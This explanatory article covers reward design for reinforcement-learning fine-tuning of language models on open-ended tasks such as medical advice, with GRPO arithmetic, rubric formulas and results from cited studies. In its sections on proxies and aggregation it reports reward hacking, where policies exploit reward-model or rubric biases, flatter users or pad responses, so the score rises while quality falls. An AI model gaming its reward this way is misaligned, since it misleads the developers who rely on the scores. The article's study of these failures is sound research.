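# Reward design for reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models on tasks without ground truth, and the role of domain experts

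## What does it mean to train a model on tasks that have no answer key?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, then adjust it for particular work, a stage called fine-tuning. One way to fine-tune a model is to give it good answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes its own attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical score called the *reward*, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*. An *episode* is one attempt, from the prompt to the finished response or the last in a series of actions.

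When a model is trained on arithmetic, a few lines of code can compute the reward by comparing the model's answer with the correct one. Medical advice, legal analysis and research writing are tasks without ground truth, meaning that no answer key or program can settle whether a response is correct. Reinforcement learning still works on these tasks because it needs only a number for each attempt. Training can proceed even when that number is wrong, which causes most of the difficulties in this subject.

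### The training loop

A widely used form of the procedure is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It repeats four steps:

1. The policy receives a prompt and writes several responses to it. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
2. A *grader*, which may be a program or another model, gives every response a reward.
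3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It changes the policy's parameters slightly, so that responses above the average become more likely and responses below it less likely.

DeepSeek trained a model for mathematics and programming over 10,400 steps, generating 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). That comes to more than five million graded responses. No panel of physicians or lawyers could read that many, so experts have to influence the policy through a grader that works without them.

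The comparison in step 3 yields a quantity called the advantage. For response $i$ in a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Suppose the policy writes four replies to a patient's question and the grader gives them 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4. The squared distances from the mean are 0.04, 0, 0 and 0.04; their average is 0.02, and the square root of that is 0.14.

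| Reply | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.41 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.6 | +0.2 | +1.41 |

Training makes D more likely and A less likely. B and C have no effect, and that would be true whether they were both decent or both bad. If the grader had added 0.3 to every reward, the advantages would be the same. The policy learns only from differences in reward within the group, so it learns nothing from a group whose rewards are identical.

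A grader that inflates every reply's score by the same amount does no harm, but one that slightly inflates the scores of long replies does, because it changes which reply ranks highest. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this problem worse. Rewards of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 also give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so a difference that may be noise changes the policy as much as a real one.

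The basic version of GRPO also gives every token of a response the same advantage. If reply D contains one dangerous sentence, that sentence becomes more likely along with the rest. Training can separate it from the good material around it only over many groups, when the sentence also appears in lower-scoring replies.

### When a program can check the answer

DeepSeek trained this model on *verifiable rewards*, which an automatic check computes. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known answer. In programming, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

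Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is verifiable to the extent that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and it can rank solutions by degree. Wei supports the law with the history of AI benchmarks and no direct measurement, so "proportional" is best read loosely. The list is still useful because it identifies what open-ended tasks tend to lack, which is agreement on what a good solution is and a check that closely tracks quality. Checking them is often slow as well. Wei also observes that people create much of this verifiability in advance. A competition problem, for example, is trivial to mark because somebody has already solved it and written down the answer.

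Even exam questions often have answers that a simple rule cannot check. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems they analysed had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could check. For questions across many subjects, the share was 45.4%. The remaining questions have correct answers, but a reader has to recognise them.

There is only weak evidence that training a model on checkable tasks also makes it better at tasks without an answer key. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares policies trained with different rewards on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests. With a correctness check as the reward, the policy scored 29.9 after training on mathematics and 35.1 after training on broader questions from the web. A model trained on 46 times as many web questions scored only 30.3. A policy trained on chat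 requests scored 61.2 when the correctness check was replaced with a reward model, which predicts which responses people prefer. AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge, so part of that gap may arise because the judge and the reward model favor similar responses. However, DeepSeek reported a similar pattern. One stage of reasoning-focused training raised an intermediate model's score on AIME, a mathematics benchmark, from 59.0% to 74.0%, while its scores on two open-ended benchmarks changed by a few points, one rising and the other falling.

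### How ground truth goes missing

A task can lack an answer key for at least three reasons. Researchers often describe such tasks as subjective. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), for instance, counts a task as non-verifiable when its evaluation criteria are subjective, and gives aesthetics and creativity as examples. This definition leaves out tasks with an objective outcome that a developer may be unable to use as a reward, such as whether a patient lives.

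One reason a task may have no answer key is that many different answers are good. DeepSeek's training data include a request for a short poem ending in the words "was tentacles all along". A program can confirm the last line but can't judge whether the poem is witty. Comparing it with a reference poem would hardly help, since a good poem need not resemble the reference. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that the same is true of medical questions, and that older metrics that measure a response's overlap with a reference answer tend to agree poorly with human preferences, because a response can differ from the reference and still be good.

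Quality may also have several dimensions, and a response can be strong on one and weak on another. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) lists factuality, relevance, completeness, organization and style. Suppose a patient asks whether a new headache is serious. One reply names every warning sign but runs to two pages of clinical vocabulary. Another is clear and kind but leaves out a sign that matters. To rank them, somebody has to decide whether omitting that sign is worse than giving a reply the patient will not finish, and the medical facts do not determine the answer.

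In other tasks, the true outcome exists but arrives too late. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) scores recorded courses of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A course gets +100 if the patient survived the hospital stay, −100 if the patient died, and 0 at every step before that. With this scoring, the designers don't have to decide in advance how to trade one physiological target against another. But a single score at the end of a hospital stay gives little information about which of many decisions helped, and researchers can't try a half-trained policy's suggestions on patients to get that score. The language model is therefore not trained on survival. It learns to propose treatments from what clinicians did, and a separate component trained on the recorded outcomes chooses among its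 proposals.

Shorter delays also cause problems. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents to predict real events and tries to collect the results the next day. Over five days of observation, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable result at the scheduled time and were discarded. When outcomes are expensive as well as slow to obtain, a predicted outcome can be used instead. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) rewards a policy's proposals for improving language models by the gain that a second model predicts, because measuring the true gain requires an expensive training experiment. It runs real experiments on a selection of proposals to keep the predictor calibrated. Because the reward is an estimate, it includes the predictor's errors.

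Legal advice can lack ground truth for all of these reasons at once. Several strategies may be sound, thoroughness must be balanced against clarity, and the court may take years to rule.

### Specification and grading

To produce a reward for such a task, somebody first has to state what good work is, which is called *specification*. Somebody or something then has to check each response against that statement, which is called *grading*. *Benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar distinction between two reasons a task can be hard to evaluate: the goal is unclear, or the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether anyone has achieved it.

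The criteria and the grading can fail independently. Suppose physicians write criteria for the headache question and forget the sign that points to bleeding in the brain. Even a flawless grader will then give full marks to replies that omit it. If the criteria are complete but the grader marks the warning as present whenever a reply mentions seeing a doctor, the reward is still wrong, and improving the criteria won't fix it. Two surveys of rubrics (lists of weighted criteria for a task) make the same distinction. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats the quality of the criteria and the faithfulness of the grading as separate questions, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) represents the generator of criteria and the evaluator separately in its formal scheme.

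Mathematics also needs a specification, though it is easy to overlook. A deterministic check makes grading simple, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, but it doesn't determine what to reward or by how much. When the written reasoning of DeepSeek's model mixed languages, the engineers added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. A program can easily compute that share, but DeepSeek still had to decide whether to reward it. In a test on a smaller model, the extra reward slightly lowered coding performance, and DeepSeek kept it because people find the result more readable.

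When a model rates a response 7 out of 10 with no stated criteria, it decides in one step what "good" means and how well the response meets that standard. An observer who disagrees with the 7 cannot tell whether the model used the wrong standard or misapplied the right one.

### Rewards as proxies

A specification never fully puts into words what people want. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ground-truth reward, which would capture the intended behaviour exactly, from the proxy reward used in training. Developers can rarely write down the ground-truth reward, so they train the model to increase the average proxy reward and assume that the ground-truth reward will rise with it.

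Verifiable rewards are often imperfect proxies too. A check on a mathematical answer usually ignores the steps that led to it and can reject a correct answer because of its format, and unit tests never cover every case. Mathematics and medicine therefore differ in degree here, but the difference is large because a policy has far fewer ways to exploit a fixed rule than a score assigned by another model.

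*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy raises the reward without improving the quality that the reward was meant to measure, or while making it worse. DeepSeek documented a case involving the helpfulness reward model it used for general requests, which it had built from 66,000 pairs of responses compared by another of its models. As training against this reward continued, the reward rose while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, declined. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes such behaviour to the policy learning to exploit biases in the reward model.

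DeepSeek responded mostly by limiting its use of preference-based rewards, confining them to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. For tasks without a reliable signal, it relied on human annotation to create examples for the model to imitate. Developers who want to do more reinforcement learning on such tasks face four questions. How should they build a score without a correct answer to check against? Who or what should do the grading, and is a frontier model, one of the most capable available, good enough for it? How do grading errors affect the policy, given that Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of training, that some errors are harmless and a few even speed up learning? And who should write the specification: the developers, another model, or domain experts, the practitioners whose judgment the reward is meant to reflect?

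## What can take the place of a correct answer as the source of the score?

Developers have at least seven substitutes for a correct answer. One requires tens of thousands of human comparisons, while another needs only a sentence of instructions. They also differ in how much of the judgment of quality they leave to a model.

### Learning the score from preferences

The older approach asks people to choose. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in score into a probability:

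$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1, it predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. After that, the reward model can score any new response by itself.

Comparing responses works well when people recognize quality more easily than they can describe it, but nobody writes down what "better" means. An annotator who likes a reply for its accuracy and one who likes it for its confident tone record the same preference. Wolfe points out that developers need many comparisons and lose control over individual aspects of quality. The reward model may also learn that preferred responses tend to be long or neatly formatted, and the policy will then produce responses with those features.

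Some of the information in preference comparisons can be extracted as written criteria. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues derive such criteria from preference data, separating explicit constraints from less tangible qualities.

### Asking a model for a rating

Asking an existing model for a single overall score takes much less human work, because people supply only the instructions. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which the grader rates a response from 1, "very poor", to 10, "excellent", and code rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. The instructions don't describe what a good medical answer contains, so the grader has to supply the criteria as well as apply them. Wolfe lists several biases of such graders, including favoring long responses and giving most responses the same few scores.

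Giving the grader a reference answer, written by an expert or a stronger model, narrows its freedom because it must rate each new response by comparison with that answer. Gunjal and colleagues tried this on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025 with physician-written criteria for each one. They trained on 3,500 of the conversations and tested on another 1,000. The policy trained on ratings against a reference scored 31.7%, compared with 23.9% for one trained on ratings made without a reference and 20.4% for one trained to imitate expert answers. At least in this experiment, expert answers were more useful for grading responses than as examples to imitate.

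But somebody has to write a reference for every training prompt, and an equally good reply may lose marks for departing from it.

### One list of principles for every task

In 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* replaced some of the annotators with a model that applied a written list of principles. For each pair of responses, the model chose one according to a principle drawn at random, such as a request to choose the less harmful response. Those choices helped to train a reward model, while human comparisons still covered helpfulness. The method still used preference learning, but people could read part of the specification. Wolfe notes that this suits safety rules, which developers revise often, because they can edit a list without collecting new data.

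Shan and Shao observe that methods of this kind assume that global principles transfer to every prompt. A principle such as "The response contains correct information" is true of every good medical reply, but a grader can't use it to determine which warning sign a reply about a headache must mention.

### A rubric for each prompt

A rubric does tell the grader this, because somebody writes it for one prompt. Chen and colleagues call the finest-grained criteria *atomic*: each asks whether a response does something, and never how well. The grader marks every criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

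$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. An answer key is the special case with a single criterion, that the response matches the known answer.

Gunjal and colleagues, whose rubrics came mostly from language models, label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and code assigns these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. A response meets a pitfall criterion by avoiding a typical mistake. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, the weights add up to 2.9, so an answer that misses only the important one scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76.

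HealthBench handles mistakes differently. Its criteria for undesirable content carry negative weights, and a response "meets" one by making the mistake. The points then come off the total above the line but, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the sum below the line includes only positive weights:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}$$

A flawless response still scores 1, but a bad one can score below zero. *RAR^2* (2026) uses the same rule for its evaluations and raises the benchmark average to zero if it is negative. The table applies both formulas to the four-item rubric, with the pitfall weighted at +0.9 in one column and −0.9 in the other.

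| Response | Pitfall worded positively | Pitfall with negative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Meets everything | 2.9/2.9 = 1.00 | 2.0/2.0 = 1.00 |
| Misses the important item | 2.2/2.9 = 0.76 | 1.3/2.0 = 0.65 |
| Makes the mistake | 2.0/2.9 = 0.69 | 1.1/2.0 = 0.55 |
| Misses the essential item | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 | 1.0/2.0 = 0.50 |

The two wordings give different scores but train the policy identically under the standard version of GRPO. Positive wording adds 0.9 to every numerator and raises every denominator from 2.0 to 2.9, but neither change alters the advantages. Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation, in which case positive wording makes the advantages about 31% smaller. The equivalence also depends on the grader judging both wordings equally well.

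The sign of a pitfall criterion is easy to get wrong. Gunjal and colleagues state that they word pitfalls positively, but their published instructions for generating medical criteria ask for pitfalls that begin "Does not mention" or "Recommends", with a weight of −1 or −2. A reply that omits a warning meets a criterion that begins "Does not mention". If code gave that criterion the standard weight of +0.9, the policy would be rewarded for the omission. It is unclear whether this affected any of their runs, but it could explain why removing the pitfalls from the rubrics left the policy's score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues attribute that result to models being bad at anticipating which mistakes matter.

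### When the weights decide

A weighted sum lets a response make up for a serious failure with minor successes. In the table above, a response without the essential item still scores at least 0.50, even though Gunjal and colleagues' instructions define an essential item as one whose absence makes the response invalid.

One of their medical rubrics shows how much can depend on the weights. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky. The rubric has these criteria:

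| Criterion | Label | Weight in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | Essential | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 | Essential | 5 |
| Explains why the correction is partial | Important | 4 |
| Shows the calculation, then the safer dose | Important | 3 |
| Uses the patient's data | Important | 3 |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 2 |
| Doesn't mention the risks of overcorrection if the full amount is given | Pitfall | −1 |

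Suppose one reply applies the formula, uses the patient's data and recommends the full 780 without a warning. Under the HealthBench rule it scores (5 + 3 − 1)/22, or 0.32. Another reply says only "about 150 milliequivalents over four hours". If the grader applies the pitfall only to replies that recommend the full amount, this second reply scores 5/22, or 0.23. If both appear in the same group, training favors the first reply, which is the dangerous one.

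The order reverses with the category weights that Gunjal and colleagues used for explicit scoring, even though the criteria and the grader's verdicts are the same. The weights now add up to 5.3, so the dangerous reply gets 1.7/5.3, or 0.32, and the terse but safe one gets 1.9/5.3, or 0.36. The result also depends on the wording of the pitfall. If the grader applied it to every reply that didn't mention the risks, the safe reply would fall to 1.0/5.3, or 0.19, and the dangerous one would again score higher. A developer who cares about the dose could set the reward to zero whenever a reply fails that criterion, rather than rely on such a narrow margin.

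The weights seem to matter much less when scores are averaged over many prompts. On the 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, the policy trained with complete rubrics scored 37.2%, the one trained without the category labels scored 38.8%, and the one trained with only the essential criteria scored 34.9%. But an average can easily hide the few prompts on which the weights determine whether a reply is safe or harmful.

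### Who adds up the criteria?

In the calculations above, the grader gives a verdict on each criterion and code does the arithmetic. Gunjal and colleagues call this *explicit aggregation*. In *implicit aggregation*, the grader reads the whole rubric and the response, then gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This is again a holistic score, but the grader now has a written standard.

Explicit aggregation records how each criterion contributed to the score, so when a reply scores badly, a developer can find the criterion responsible, see whether the grader misjudged it, and change its weight if necessary. Implicit aggregation loses that record, but it lets the grader decide how much each of the rubric's criteria counts. A grader that understands medicine can decide that a fivefold overdose outweighs a correctly applied formula, whatever weights the rubric gives them. Implicit aggregation also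 takes only one judgment per response. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics contain 7.5 criteria on average, so checking each one separately takes seven or eight.

So far, the comparisons favor implicit aggregation. Gunjal and colleagues found a small advantage for it and described fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a much larger advantage for a model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 47.6 with implicit aggregation and 29.5 with an ordinary rubric reward. Each score is an average over three seeds, with a spread of about one point. That study examines policies that learn to exploit rubrics, so the gap may be smaller where exploitation is less of a problem.

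### The main experiment in *Rubrics as Rewards*

Gunjal and colleagues compared these rewards directly by using them to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters. They trained some policies on about 20,000 medical prompts and others on about 20,000 science prompts, using GRPO for 300 steps and sampling 16 responses to each prompt. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini graded the responses. The researchers tested the medical policies on HealthBench and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult multiple-choice science questions.

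According to the abstract of the 2026 conference version, the best rubric reward beat direct ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative gains. The July 2025 preprint had reported up to 28%, on a subset of 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Papernotes' *Rubrics as Rewards*, a summary of the conference version that appears to be machine-written, lists the following scores:

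| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None: Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 31.7 |
| None: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's own tuned version | 22.7 | 35.0 |
| Direct rating | 25.5 | 34.8 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 28.9 | 36.5 |
| Four generic criteria, explicit | 12.5 | 31.7 |
| Rubric for each prompt, explicit | 29.7 | 36.9 |
| Rubric for each prompt, implicit | 31.2 | 37.6 |

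The table doesn't quite match the 31% gain in the abstract. An increase from 25.5 to 31.2 is a gain of 22%, so either the 31% refers to another comparison or one of the figures is wrong. The order of the methods does agree with what Gunjal and colleagues write.

If the scores are right, the best policy beats the one trained on direct ratings by 5.7 points on HealthBench, and a reference answer without a rubric accounts for 3.4 of those points. The rubrics were written from reference answers, so much of the benefit may come from the information in those answers. Turning the answers into criteria adds the other 2.3 points on HealthBench and 1.1 points (about two questions) on GPQA-Diamond.

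The policy trained with the generic criteria, which require a reply to be correct, complete, concise and helpful, scored less than half as much on HealthBench as the policy whose grader had no criteria. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the prompt-specific requirements that such a list misses. Coarse rewards may also have contributed, because four equally weighted criteria allow only five possible values, so many responses in a group will tie.

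Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the grader both in training and on HealthBench, so a policy that had learned what this grader scores highly would look better than it was. GPQA-Diamond is a more independent check because it has correct answers, and the gains there are small. They tested every model ten times on GPQA-Diamond, shuffling the answer options, and give 95% confidence intervals for the mean. Those intervals show how much a finished model's score varies between tests, but not how much it would vary between training runs.

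### Programs for the parts that code can check

Even an open-ended request often contains a requirement that a program can check, such as a word limit or a forbidden phrase. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) extract a checklist from each instruction. A model judges how well a response satisfies each item, specialized programs verify the items that can be checked by code, and the score is a weighted combination of the results. They use the scores to pick a better and a worse response to each prompt, then train the policy to prefer the better one, which is simpler than GRPO.

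"Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models" compared several methods of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five benchmarks. Only the checklist method improved results on all five. It added 4 points to the hard satisfaction rate on FollowBench, 6 points on InFoBench and 3 points to the win rate on Arena-Hard. The title claims more than this evidence supports, because FollowBench and InFoBench both test whether a model follows the separate parts of an instruction, which is very close to what a checklist rewards.

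*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines a rubric, a holistic score and code in one reward:

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

The rubric score $s_r$ is the weighted average of verdicts of yes (1), partly (0.5) and no (0). The code score $s_c$ is the share of programs that the response passes, and the holistic score $s_g$ is a rating out of 10, divided by 10. If a prompt contains nothing that code can check, $s_c$ drops out and the denominator becomes $1 + \alpha$. The weight of the holistic score is $\alpha$, which the developers reduce steadily during training. Suppose a letter satisfies 80% of its rubric by weight, passes one of two programs and earns a rating of 6. With $\alpha = 1$, its reward is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.63.

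This work gives some of the best evidence on how the reward types differ because it includes a controlled comparison. Only the reward changed, while the policy, prompts, training settings and budget stayed the same. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and WritingBench uses a model to assess longer pieces of writing.

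| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Existing preference reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Holistic score only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and holistic score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, holistic score and code | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The preference reward model produced the best writing of the three single signals but made the policy slightly worse at following instructions. Rubrics helped with both. Adding a holistic score to the rubric gained about a point on IFEval and half a point on WritingBench, though the WritingBench gain is roughly the size of the variation between runs. Code helped most on IFEval, as expected, since it rewards the kind of requirement IFEval tests. Which type of reward is better depends heavily on the benchmark.

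How well a scorer ranks finished responses imperfectly predicts how useful it is in training. On RewardBench 2, which tests how well a scorer identifies better responses, the holistic score got 80.0 and the rubric score got 77.0. But the model trained with the rubric score matched the one trained with the holistic score on IFEval and beat it by almost five points on WritingBench.

### The policy as its own grader

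A developer can also use the policy, or a copy of it, as the grader. Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K2, a large open model it released in 2025. The model writes several responses, and the same model, acting as a critic, compares them in pairs. It judges them by a core list of values, by criteria that Moonshot's staff wrote for particular kinds of request, and by rules against known tricks, such as opening with praise for the user. Moonshot kept training the critic on tasks with verifiable rewards, hoping this would also improve its judgment on tasks without them.

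*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model that the Korean company NAVER built from Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. For open-ended consultations, a fixed copy of the original Gemma model graded the policy being trained from it. In the first round of reinforcement learning, the grader gave one rating based on a rubric written in advance, which is implicit aggregation. In the second, it wrote new rubrics during training and marked each criterion separately, and code added up the results.

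Those later rubrics can also avoid the main weakness of reference answers. For each prompt, the grader received good responses from four different models alongside the policy's current attempts, and wrote criteria based on all of them. NAVER did not allow any criterion to require similarity to a reference's wording, structure or final answer. A reply could therefore earn full marks with an approach that none of the four references used.

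Self-grading needs no second model, but the grader may share the policy's errors. If both have learned the same wrong dose, the grader will reward answers that give it. Wolfe notes that model graders favor their own output and struggle to assess answers to problems they can't solve. Shan and Shao warn that when the grading criteria change together with the policy, the two can reinforce each other and drift.

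NAVER's model, tested without a reasoning stage, improved from 22.95 to 41.87 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. A separate model, GPT-5-mini, assigned these scores, so the training grader's biases can't explain the whole gain. Self-grading doesn't account for all of it either, because before reinforcement learning the consultation model had imitated 50,000 responses from Kimi-K3, which also wrote the first set of rubrics. The scores are also not adjusted for length, although longer responses tend to meet more criteria.

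### What developers report using

Commercial services have left most of the choice of scoring method to the customer. When OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning to outside developers in 2025, it ran the training, but developers had to specify how responses would be scored. They could compare a response with a reference text, have a model score it, run their own Python code, or combine these in a formula.

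Scale AI, where researchers developed *Rubrics as Rewards*, has since changed how it uses the weights. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) still use the weights that people assigned when they evaluate a policy, but during training they shift the emphasis to the criteria that the policy can currently learn from. The weights in the reward therefore no longer have to reflect how much each criterion matters to people.

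NAVER chooses the reward according to the task. About 38,000 of its training prompts are examination questions and diagnoses with known answers, and for these a program compares the policy's answer with the reference. If a diagnosis doesn't match, a model checks whether the two names differ only in form. NAVER uses rubrics only for the 12,000 prompts in which a patient or clinician asks for open-ended help. The team trained a separate specialist model for each kind of task, then trained a single model to learn from all of them.

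NAVER took this detour because combining all the rewards in one run gave weaker results. The resulting policy achieved 89% of the specialists' improvement on HealthBench Hard, but its score on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult examination questions, fell about three points below the original model's. Part of that drop may not be due to combining the rewards, because the run began from a model that had already been trained to imitate consultation responses, and NAVER had found that this kind of training also lowers examination scores.

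## When does a score give the model something to learn from?

GRPO learns only from differences in score among responses to the same prompt. If all the responses fail or all of them pass, the policy has nothing to learn from, even when the grader makes no mistakes.

### When every response gets the same score

Suppose each response passes with probability $p$, independently of the others. In a group of $G$ responses, the chance that all pass or all fail is

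$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $G = 8$, the first term is negligible and the second is $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, so about 43% of groups give the policy nothing to learn from.

| Chance that one response passes | Groups of 8 without signal | Groups of 16 without signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% |

A pass-or-fail reward therefore gives the policy little to learn from on prompts it almost always fails, which are often the ones its developers most want it to learn. Larger groups help, and some developers discard the uninformative groups and sample new ones. Both approaches require extra computation to generate and grade more responses.

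Partial credit breaks many of the ties. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that a pass-or-fail check has two possible scores, while a rubric can have a different score for nearly every combination of criteria met. Suppose a rubric has seven criteria and each response has a 10% chance of meeting each one. If the criteria were independent, all eight responses would miss every criterion in only $0.9^{56}$, or 0.3%, of groups. The real figure would be higher, because a response with the wrong diagnosis tends to miss several criteria at once. When a response meets two criteria and another meets none, the first scores higher, so training can reinforce it.

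*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets a design requirement that rewards should vary whenever the responses in a group differ in quality. Counts of yes-or-no verdicts meet this requirement only partly, because they often tie. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared such counts with scores based on the grader's confidence in each verdict. On one dataset, with the small model Mistral-7B as grader, the confidence scores ranked all the responses correctly in 75% of groups, compared with 31% for the counts.

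With confidence scores, a criterion on which the grader is usually decisive moves the total more than an equally weighted one on which the grader hesitates. Fan and colleagues used the true labels to equalize the criteria's influence, but the share of correctly ordered groups fell from 75% to 70%, partly because the rescaling magnified errors on the weaker criteria.

Partial credit can help even where an answer key exists. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, Bi, Liu and colleagues report average gains of 5.4% to 8.4% over training with a verifiable reward in mathematics, physics, chemistry and general reasoning. Their method also uses rubrics to guide the policy's attempts, so partial credit may explain only some of the gain.

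### Vanguard's experiment with search queries

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested several degrees of partial credit at the investment company Vanguard. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to rewrite questions as search queries, which a fixed search system then used to find passages. Their reward blends two scores:

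$$R = a\,R_{\text{retrieval}} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{expert}}$$

The retrieval score rises when more passages contain the answer and when they appear higher in the results. If only one of the top ten passages contains the answer, the query scores about 0.47 when that passage comes first and 0.16 when it comes seventh. A pass-or-fail reward based on the top three results would be zero when the passage comes seventh, the same as for a query that found nothing. Code lowers the retrieval score if the query drops important words from the question or is badly formed.

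For the expert score, a language model rates the query 0, 1 or 2 on each of four criteria derived from about 100 expert-graded examples. The weights are 0.35 for preserving the question's intent, 0.25 for keeping the key names and terms, 0.25 for being specific, and 0.15 for being well formed.

Before training, the researchers sampled eight rewrites per question and counted the groups of eight in which the rewards differed. Recall@3 is the share of test questions for which the top three passages included an answer.

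| Method | Groups with differing rewards | Recall@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | n/a | 71.91 |
| Prompted model, no reinforcement learning | n/a | 67.90 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 6.5% | 67.96 |
| Retrieval reward in coarse steps | 17.5% | 68.54 |
| Retrieval score only | 41.4% | 71.94 |
| Retrieval and expert scores | 43.9–44.6% | 73.62–74.00 |

The abstract's gain of "up to 6%" is the difference between 74.00 and 67.96, or six percentage points. The pass-or-fail reward is a weak baseline, though, because its policy did no better than a prompted model and worse than a system that searched for the original question. The best blend gained 2.09 points over no rewriting. Bansal and colleagues also resampled groups whose scores had no spread in the runs with partial credit, but not in the pass-or-fail run, where resampling would have hidden the problem they wanted to show.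 The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

Near misses may have been the smaller part of that problem. Under the pass-or-fail reward, all eight rewrites failed in 18.34% of groups. If this figure and the 6.5% describe the same groups, all eight succeeded in about 75%, so most of the groups with no spread in scores would have come from questions that were too easy. Even with the blended reward, more than half of the groups had no spread, perhaps because the model often wrote the same query several times.

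Spread alone also wasn't enough to improve recall. The retrieval score produced almost as many informative groups as the blend, yet the policy trained on it only matched the recall of the original questions. It may have learned to leave the questions nearly unchanged, since the score penalizes dropped words. Adding the expert criteria produced the remaining gain and made the policy less dependent on the cutoff used in training. When tested on the top three results after training on the top ten, the retrieval-only policy lost 2.96 points, while the blended policies lost at most 0.42.

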